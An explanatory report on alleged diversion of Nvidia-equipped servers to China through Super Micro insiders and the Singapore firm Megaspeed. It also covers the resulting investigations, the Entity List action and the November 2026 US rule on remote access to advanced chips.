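In a New York case, prosecutors allege that people inside Super Micro Computer, a server manufacturer in San Jose, California, helped buyers get past compliance reviews. One of the accused is the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. The case is much larger than the one in Atlanta, where a seller's compliance review ended the order.

A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the first indictment on 19 March 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025 at the direction of Liaw and others, and "massive quantities" of servers went on to China without a licence. On 8 December the court unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the first. According to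 the department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the new indictment adds a Chinese executive who allegedly acted for Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose ownership is in dispute. One defendant from the March indictment has pleaded guilty, and nobody has stood trial yet.

### The people charged

| Person | Role, according to prosecutors | Status in December 2026 |
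|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, US citizen | Co-founder, director and senior vice president at Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, Taiwanese citizen | General manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, Taiwanese citizen | Outside broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty in October, awaiting sentence |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao, 52, Chinese citizen | Owner and chief executive of a Chinese electronics company | Fugitive |

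In March, prosecutors charged Liaw, Chang and Sun with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each. The December indictment brings the same three counts against Liaw, Chang and Shao, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Because each count is for agreeing to break the law, prosecutors don't have to prove that every defendant handled every shipment.

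### The route through Taiwan

The Southeast Asian buyer appears in the March indictment only as "Company-1". Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at Company-1 what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants, brokers and Company-1 executives allegedly used encrypted messages to agree on quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to hide the scheme.

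The servers first moved between two Super Micro sites, then went to a customer whose purchase may not have needed a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice does not name the customer's country, but locally owned buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand generally did not need a licence at the time. The false documents that Company-1 and the defendants allegedly prepared were therefore meant first to deceive Super Micro. If its staff believed that Company-1 was the end user, nobody would apply for a licence and BIS would have nothing to review.

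The March announcement values Company-1's purchases at $2.5 billion and says that at least $510 million worth of servers assembled in the United States went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted, which the announcement does not claim. Prosecutors may have singled out American-assembled servers because US jurisdiction is easier to establish over them than over servers assembled in Taiwan.

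Judging by the dates, the surge may also have been an attempt to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement, which was due to apply from 15 May. The March announcement gives no reason for the surge.

Even the smaller figure, $510 million, is far above anything in the broker cases and about 38 times the value of all the shipments that C4ADS found in trade data for 2023 to 2025. At the average price in the Atlanta order, roughly $227,000 per server, it would buy about 2,250 servers. If each held eight H100s, they would contain 18,000 chips, six times the number that makes a supercomputer under the EAR. The servers in the New York case contained B200s as well as H100s and H200s, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the March indictment. The B200, a Blackwell chip, costs more, but even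 at twice the price the money would buy about 9,000 chips.

James Barnacle, who heads the FBI's New York office, gave a lower number, "hundreds of servers", in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. At that count, each server would have to cost more than half a million dollars for the total to reach $510 million.

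### Holds, leases and a friendly auditor

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance department became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is said to have arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see. He also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

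The leases seemed to explain where Company-1 could run so many servers. At the Atlanta price, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so running them all would take roughly 110 megawatts, enough for a very large data centre. The true figure depends on the mix of servers, but using even half that much power would leave evidence that a lease alone would not, such as a grid connection and electricity bills. An auditor who asked for that evidence, or to see the machines running, would have been harder to satisfy.

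A compliance department relies on sales staff for much of its information about customers. If they lie, its review starts from false information. In this case, one of the people accused of lying was also a director of the company, with far more authority than the people who had put the shipments on hold. The Atlanta seller's review worked partly because, as far as is alleged, nobody on the seller's side wanted it to fail.

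### Replica servers in a warehouse

The best-known allegation is that the defendants placed thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines, where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China. Photographs show some of the dummies in a rented warehouse, in connection with an August 2025 audit by Super Micro.

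Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again when the Commerce Department came to verify the shipments that December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker are said to have unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the replicas, and then put the replicas back in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work.

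An inspector who only counted boxes would have found the expected number. Checking serial numbers against the invoices might also have failed, if the stickers carried the real machines' numbers. Opening a box and switching on the server would expose a replica at once, but the inspector would have to choose the box, because a company that kept some real servers could steer the inspector towards them. Even if half the boxes held real machines, five chosen at random would all be real only about 3 per cent of the time.

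The U.S. Department of Justice does not say whether either inspection succeeded. The replicas were still in use in December, which suggests that the August audit had not exposed them, or at least that Company-1 did not think it had. The Commerce Department may already have been suspicious when it visited. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 8 December 2026 that the investigation had been running for more than a year, which would mean it began before or around the time of the visit. The $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone to China about seven months before the visit, so even a perfect inspection could only have discovered that they were missing.

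### What the December indictment adds

The March indictment described brokers with customers in China, and the new one names a buyer for some of the orders. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for Nvidia-equipped servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China, and used his own companies as a front to hide whom he was buying for.

Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, but Liaw allegedly kept working with Shao. Inquisitr reports that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Farrell (2026) reports in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* that some of the servers contained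 Blackwell chips. Neither account states how many were delivered.

Other messages suggest that Liaw valued Shao as a customer. Around 1 April 2025, he thanked Shao for "bringing big business". In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list. The next month, Liaw told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia-equipped servers and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?"

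If the messages are genuine and complete, they are strong evidence that Liaw knew the Japanese company was not the real buyer. They are weaker evidence that he knew the servers would go to China. Megaspeed is in Singapore, and he could have known that it was buying under another name without knowing that the servers would leave Southeast Asia. Prosecutors will probably need other evidence that he knew about China, such as messages about delivery addresses, or Sun's testimony if he gives any.

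It also seems unlikely that Megaspeed is Company-1. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed starting in February 2025, but Company-1 was still receiving huge deliveries in April and May. Prosecutors seem to be describing at least two purchasing channels, one through Company-1 and one through Shao.

The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to the Justice Department, one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors also say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, and Inquisitr mentions a conglomerate among them. These alleged links make military use more plausible than it would be for an ordinary cloud company, but neither claim is an allegation that a particular server helped design a missile. A company that makes radar parts could buy servers to resell them,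 and a conglomerate with military ties may also have a large civilian business.

### One guilty plea

Sun first pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea on 8 October 2026. In a deal with prosecutors, he admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that his sentencing is due on 8 September 2027 and that the terms of any cooperation have not been disclosed.

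The plea makes it much harder to doubt that some servers were diverted. It does not prove the $2.5 billion figure or anyone else's role, and a jury is not allowed to treat one defendant's plea as proof that another is guilty. Sun's testimony could matter more, since he allegedly handled both the replicas and the Japanese order.

Liaw denies the charges, and his lawyers declined to comment on the December indictment, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Shao is believed to be in China, and it was unclear in December whether he had a lawyer. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan, so Liaw may be the only one of the three to stand trial. Megaspeed, which prosecutors have not charged, said in November that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business"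 and has procedures to comply with US export controls.

### How Super Micro and Nvidia replied

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro either. In March the company put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its relationship with Sun and said the alleged conduct broke its policies, as eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reported. Liaw then resigned from the board. The chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to stakeholders that the defendants had deceived the company too. Its independent directors opened an investigation with an outside law firm. In August the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, and in December it blamed "three rogue individuals".

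The indictment partly supports this account, since prosecutors describe Super Micro's compliance team as a target of the deception. But the sales also brought the company revenue, and American law can hold a company liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. The statement about "current" leaders also leaves out Liaw, who was a senior leader at the time of the sales. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, sent Super Micro a second subpoena in April 2026, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). A subpoena demands information and is not a finding of wrongdoing.

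When prosecutors announced the first charges, Gizmodo noted that Nvidia had called reports of this type of smuggling "far-fetched" as recently as December 2025. Nvidia replied in March that it maintains strict compliance measures and does not support diverted systems, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. After the December indictment, it said it was cooperating with the government. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) points out that the charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of direct involvement.

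A week earlier, Huang had told Congress that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. He also testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". This fits the alleged route, in which Nvidia supplied Super Micro, Super Micro supplied Company-1 and Company-1 supplied buyers in China. But Liaw and Chang worked for Super Micro, Nvidia's direct customer. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia has since delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export violations.

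### Charges based on destination

In presenting their case, prosecutors rely on where the servers went and do not mention the supercomputer rule. The U.S. Department of Justice cites the licence requirement for sending advanced AI chips, and servers that contain them, to China and Hong Kong. It says neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to export or reexport the servers to China. John Eisenberg, then the department's head of national security, accused the defendants of hiding the "true destination" of the technology.

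The other two conspiracy counts also concern the servers' location. Smuggling here means sending goods out of the country in breach of the law, and the breach is the missing licence for China. Defrauding the United States includes obstructing the government's work by deceit. The replicas prepared for the Commerce Department allegedly hid the servers' location from inspectors, so they would count as evidence even if no real server were traced to a Chinese address.

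These servers required a licence for any buyer in China, whether it made radars or ran an online shop. The military links emphasised in the December announcement therefore matter more to how serious the offence was than to whether there was one.

Prosecutors could perhaps have used the supercomputer rule, since the quantities are large enough. But they would have had to show that particular servers went into a single system that exceeded the threshold within the volume limit, and that the defendants knew this. The buyers' data centres are in China, where American investigators cannot measure the halls or count the racks.

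The 256 servers that Liaw asked Shao to order show how uncertain such a charge could be. If each held eight H100s, together they would have about 137 single-precision petaflops, well below the threshold of 200. At the chips' higher double-precision speed, they would also have about 137 double-precision petaflops, above the threshold of 100. The defence could argue over which circuits count and whether the buyer had installed all the servers in one place. Under the rule on advanced chips, sending a single server to China without a licence is enough for a charge.

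## The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, the Singapore company named in the December indictment, rents out the computing power of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US officials have been investigating it since 2024. They have not charged the company, which says it follows US export rules.

Reports about Megaspeed often merge three questions: whether it was under Chinese control when it bought its chips, whether chips left the data centres where they were supposed to be, and whether it could lawfully rent computing power to Chinese customers. The table shows why the questions need separate answers. It covers H100 servers delivered to a buyer in Malaysia in April 2025, when Megaspeed was buying heavily, and assumes that no other control applied.

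| Buyer's ultimate parent | What happened to the servers | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside China | Stayed in Malaysia, rented to a Chinese company | Generally no |
| In China | Stayed in Malaysia, rented to anyone | Yes, for the purchase |
| Outside China | Sent on to China | Yes, for the shipment to China |
| In China | Sent on to China | Yes, for both |

### A very large buyer

Tom's Hardware describes Megaspeed as the former 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. BIS also lists "7Road International" as an alias for Megaspeed's companies in Singapore and Thailand. Megaspeed now calls itself a "premier business partner of Nvidia" and has data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Thairath Online.

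From its launch in 2023 until November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records cited in *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. That is about $34,000 per GPU, a plausible price for this class of hardware. If every GPU was at least as fast as an H100, they would be enough for about 45 supercomputers as the EAR defines them. But the supercomputer rule would not have covered machines that stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia.

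Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rush is weak evidence of smuggling, because an honest data-centre company would also have wanted its chips before it needed a licence.

### Who controlled the company

The headquarters test largely determined whether sellers needed a licence to supply Megaspeed. The 7Road connection is a reason to ask about Chinese ownership, but it doesn't establish who owned Megaspeed in 2025.

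C4ADS used corporate records to study Megaspeed's ultimate beneficial owners, the people who own the company directly or through holding companies. It found a "web" of owners who "may have ties" to China. This does not show that a Chinese company controlled Megaspeed, because an owner's ties to China could be through citizenship, family or another business.

Corporate records also don't always show who controls a company. They list shareholders and directors, but a shareholder may hold the shares for someone else under a private agreement. Singapore requires companies to keep a register of the people who control them, but only the authorities can see it.

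Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Having no Chinese shareholders would not establish who made the company's decisions. In a letter published in October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked the Commerce Department to investigate. The letter describes nearly empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia, where the few employees rarely saw the company's executives. Most of the executives were based in China, according to the letter, and the chief executive, James Tan, was a Singaporean living in Shanghai. Cotton was retelling a press report, so the letter is not independent evidence. But if the report was accurate, BIS could argue that the company was headquartered in Shanghai, whatever its registered address.

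Official accounts pay more attention to Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that she was a director and managing director of Megaspeed from March to November 2023. Yet US officials describe her as its chief executive in June 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang*, calls her the company's chief executive at the time of the investigation, its chairperson and "one of the key controllers". The December indictment refers to an unnamed "Owner-1". According to Farrell, this person's corporate history matches Huang's. Prosecutors allege that Owner-1 kept a leadership role after stepping down as managing director in November 2023.

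Singapore's police concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to the country, but found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations they were investigating. US prosecutors have not charged her. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

A seller that checked only Megaspeed's current directors in April 2025 could therefore have missed someone whom Singapore considers a key controller. But even her role does not settle whether sales to Megaspeed required a license. The EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China, but its headquarters test concerns where companies are located, and a controller who lives in Hong Kong is not the same as a parent company based there.

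Investigators also have to establish who controlled Megaspeed at the time of each purchase. Evidence about 7Road in 2023 or the shareholders in 2026 helps only if investigators can connect it to the orders placed in spring 2025.

### Imports and the chips on site

More than half of the imported hardware by value was from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. When Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres, they saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs, according to inventory details the company shared with US officials. If Blackwell chips made up the same share by number, at least 68,000 should have been somewhere in the region.

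Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. It would not say whether the number of chips in storage accounted for the difference. In mid-November 2025 it said the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

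Chips in storage could reasonably explain at least part of the gap. A company that buys most of its hardware in six weeks may need many months to find enough power and space to run it. According to Cotton's letter, US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, which supports this explanation for those chips.

The power supply at Megaspeed's main site suggests that many chips must have been elsewhere. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Bridge Data Centres, a company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed in Malaysia. At about 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s:

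68,400 kilowatts ÷ 10 kilowatts per server × 8 chips per server ≈ 55,000 chips

This was Megaspeed's largest site by far, but it could have run only about 40 per cent of the 136,000 chips. The share would be lower still for Blackwell chips, which draw more power. The calculation doesn't show that any chips went to China, because Megaspeed had other sites and may have kept thousands of servers in storage.

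In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that it had replaced Megaspeed with Zenlayer, a cloud provider based in Los Angeles, for all 68.4 megawatts. It gave no reason. Nvidia had seen large quantities of servers at the site a few months earlier, and it is not publicly known where they went. Nvidia declined to say whether it had known of the change or had visited since.

Singapore's police were investigating whether servers had been sent on from Malaysia, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. Malaysia's trade ministry said in late 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations. A year later, the U.S. Department of Justice made the strongest public allegation, accusing Shuwei Shao and others of diverting servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

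In a 2024 presentation, Megaspeed told investors that the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner had been built "in a specific area", according to a translation from Mandarin. It did not name the area. Bloomberg's investigation also found a Chinese company that used the same branding as Megaspeed and advertised jobs near a Shanghai site that involved working on restricted Nvidia GPUs. The advertisements could mean that the chips are in China, but engineers in Shanghai can also manage servers in Malaysia remotely.

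### Renting to Alibaba

Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites. Nvidia said the rules permitted these rentals as cloud services. BIS had not yet restricted remote access, so the rentals generally needed no licence if Megaspeed was not under Chinese control.

The legality of Megaspeed's rental business depended on whether it had bought the chips lawfully. If Megaspeed was Chinese-controlled and bought chips without a required licence, General Prohibition Ten could also have applied to a customer that knew of the breach. Whether Alibaba faced legal risk as a customer therefore depended on who controlled Megaspeed and what Alibaba knew.

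The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) also refers to a financing link between Alibaba and Megaspeed. A customer that helps pay for hardware may gain influence over how the provider uses it. But cloud companies often need large customers in order to raise money, and financing alone would not make Alibaba the parent company of Megaspeed.

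### Two governments investigate

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, according to a joint statement by Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month.

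Nvidia has not explained how this decision fits with its assurances later that year, though a supplier can stop sales as a precaution without having found any diversion. Customs records also show that Megaspeed received another batch of Blackwell chips in November 2025, five months after the listing, and it is unclear why. Server makers or distributors might have been filling old orders, or Megaspeed might have bought through other companies. Prosecutors allege that it had done so before, through a Japanese company.

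Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025. The companies being investigated had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without selling them in Singapore. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the police looked for offences under local law, such as false declarations about the purchases. They could not rely on the companies' declarations and also needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up.

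On 24 June 2025 BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed, with Alice Huang present. The US departments call it an "enforcement action" that BIS conducted together with Singaporean law enforcement, while Singapore calls it a voluntary check. Singapore also says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed at that point, four months into its own investigation. Its police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport. Neither government has published the check's findings.

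Singapore asked the US authorities for help on 7 July because Super Micro, which supplied servers relevant to the case, was cooperating only to a limited extent with Singapore's police. It repeated the request several times from September but says it had still received little information or assistance by November 2026. US prosecutors were investigating people at Super Micro during part of this period and may not have wanted to share evidence before bringing charges, but they have not given a reason.

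Singapore's decision on Huang is hard to interpret because the police had not been able to compare the declarations fully with records abroad when they found insufficient evidence in February 2026. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. None of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

### The email from Nvidia's lawyer

In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents working on the case. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book, according to a Commerce official.

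Some officials thought the contact broke normal procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work, the Times reported, and took over the investigation.

Companies' lawyers regularly speak to investigators, and Nvidia had reason to do so after Commerce asked for its records. This email was unusual because it mentioned permission from the agents' own boss, which they might have taken as pressure. But Kessler reportedly replied that they should carry on as normal, and the agents refused the meeting, so there is no public evidence that the email changed what they did.

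In their joint statement, the US departments mention neither the email nor a pause. They say the Department of Justice took the lead after the June end-use check. Both accounts could be true, because the email came in August, after the check. Cases also normally move to Justice when they become criminal, since BIS can investigate and impose civil penalties but only the Justice Department can prosecute. It is still disputed whether the email hastened the transfer and whether the pause delayed investigators.

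The Commerce Department says that it has been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and that it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's timeline, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The timeline also notes that most of the story about the email comes from unnamed officials.

### A confirmed criminal case

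The two departments confirmed the criminal investigation on 16 November 2026, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reports. They did not specify which reports, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) notes. They also said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

Publicity about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had drawn attention to the case. He is not related to Alice Huang. Nvidia's board was investigating whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and the chairs of three House committees had asked him to a closed briefing. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Colette Kress became interim chief executive. On 24 November, Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) cited a CNBC report that he was returning to lead the company,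 and reports from 8 December again call him chief executive. According to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026), the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law.

On the day Huang resigned, Megaspeed said that it took its export-control obligations "extremely seriously" and had cooperated with the US authorities. It had also hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. If investigators can match the serial numbers to Nvidia's sales records and see the machines for themselves, the inventory could settle much of the argument about missing chips, though it would not show who controlled Megaspeed when it bought them.

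### The Entity List

In late November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Sellers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not state that any of them had diverted chips.

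One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to the CNBC report. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation.

BIS acted about two years after Commerce opened its investigation and 17 months after the end-use check. Officials had already begun to disagree publicly about who was responsible for the delay. According to Public Trust Tracker, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen". Three days later President Trump said of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it."

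Waiting may have been reasonable, because a listing warns a company that it is under suspicion, which can lead people to move goods or destroy records. But Megaspeed had known of the investigation since at least the June 2025 check, so the need for secrecy explains less of the delay after that.

The listing restricts new sales to Megaspeed without requiring proof of who owns it, but it does not recover the chips Megaspeed already has. Investigators still need to locate those chips, and Megaspeed no longer has the Malaysian site where Nvidia saw large numbers of its servers in 2025.

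## The November 2026 rule on data centres and five transit countries

Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba generally needed no US licence because BIS had not treated renting out computing power as an export. BIS took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a written interpretation of its rules, and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In BIS's view, an export meant sending hardware or software code out of the country, or making software available for download abroad. A foreign customer who ran a program remotely on someone else's server received only the results, so there was no export as long as the customer could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

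The opinions became much more important once BIS restricted the chips themselves. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still train a model on one in Johor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting through the cloud as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the hardware.

Some members of Congress thought BIS lacked the power to stop this. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes.

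BIS released its own interim final rule on 16 November 2026. Such a rule takes effect before the public comments on it and can change afterwards. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for one that BIS has to administer.

The rule's new § 744.24 of the EAR makes the licence for a chip depend on who will rent it, so BIS can rely on its established power over goods without redefining renting as exporting. The section doesn't appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a Virginia data centre, because selling chips to that data centre is a domestic sale. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it.

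### How § 744.24 works

A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a "significant" amount of computing power. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers access by any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The data centre can be in any foreign country. The licence requirement applies to the chips in 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory, the computers in 4A090, products with similar performance under other codes, and related software and technology.

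"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in the EAR, and the test applies at the time of each transaction. Suppose a server maker sells 100 servers, each with eight H100s, to an operator in Osaka in January 2027. The server maker needs a licence if it knows that the operator will rent them all to a company in Hangzhou. This is true even if the rental goes through a reseller in Singapore, because the rule also covers indirect access.

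If the operator has no Chinese customers in January and signs up the Hangzhou company in June, the server maker has done nothing wrong. The operator then needs the licence, because § 744.24 also covers later changes of use. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies to whoever has the chips at the time, including second-hand buyers.

The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods below a set share of controlled US content, but anyone who knows of a prohibited end use cannot claim this exemption. A server maker outside the United States that knows of such a use is therefore subject to the rule even if American parts make up only a small share of the server's value.

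Under BIS's wording, the requirement depends on what the data centre does as well as on what happens to a particular delivery. Once an operator's Chinese customers have access to more than the permitted amount, a seller who knows this seems to need a licence even for chips meant for the operator's other customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the computing they provide to others.

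BIS reviews applications case by case, but a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial if it applies to buy the same chips. BIS is therefore more open to a Chinese company renting chips abroad than owning them there. When the company rents, the hardware at least stays with an owner that BIS can hold responsible.

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, gives TikTok's local operations as an example. But a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and an operator may not be able to tell the difference without looking at what its customer is running. The exemption applies only to the remote-access control, so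 the older headquarters test still applies if TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, buys the chips itself.

### The threshold in chips

BIS sets the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, added up across chips. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per chip ≈ 760 chips

This is 95 servers of eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so about 335 of them, or 42 servers, are enough.

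TPP measures speed rather than hours of use, so a customer that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon has access to more than the threshold, while one that rents 750 all year does not. In about five months, the customer with 750 could complete a training run similar to the final one for V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that was among the leading open models when it came out in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that this run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. The best models of late 2026 need far more computing, so the threshold is a greater obstacle to a company competing at the frontier than to one a couple of years behind it.

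It is less clear whose use counts towards the threshold. Wiley describes it in terms of access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". An operator that rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms would be below the threshold if each firm is counted separately, as Wiley's wording suggests, but above it if their use is added together, as Morrison Foerster's suggests.

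An operator also has to add up the chips in "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and 400 across the strait in Batam, and runs the two sites as one system, the total is 800. But a Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators. That would be an awkward way to train one large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly over long distances. It would work much better for running finished models or for many separate experiments.

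### Compared with the supercomputer rule

Both rules depend on what the seller knows about a large computing system, but they measure different things.

| | Supercomputer rule, § 744.23 | Remote-access rule, § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Double- or single-precision petaflops | TPP |
| Threshold | 100 or 200 petaflops | 12,000,000 TPP |
| Equivalent in H100s | About 1,500 to 3,000 | About 760 |
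| Space | Within 41,600 cubic feet | No volume limit, and linked sites count together |
| Location of the system | In or destined to Macau or a D:5 country | Any foreign country |
| Chinese connection | The system's location | The customers' headquarters |
| Goods covered | Many chips and computers, including ordinary processors | Advanced AI chips and computers that contain them |

The 760 H100s provide about 51 single-precision petaflops, roughly a quarter of the supercomputer threshold. TPP is a better unit for AI because it counts the low-precision arithmetic that the supercomputer definition ignores. Counting linked sites together also avoids having to decide whether two halls on one campus fit within 41,600 cubic feet.

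The new rule also places a duty on data-centre operators, who can see the whole system, unlike a distributor that supplies part of a supercomputer. An operator knows how many chips it rents out and to which accounts, though it may not know who is behind those accounts.

### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule generally requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the size of the order. In 2023, a locally owned company in Malaysia could order any number of H100s without a licence, but it must now wait for BIS to approve its supplier's application. BIS can therefore vet the buyer before the chips are shipped, which it could not do with most of the purchases in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases.

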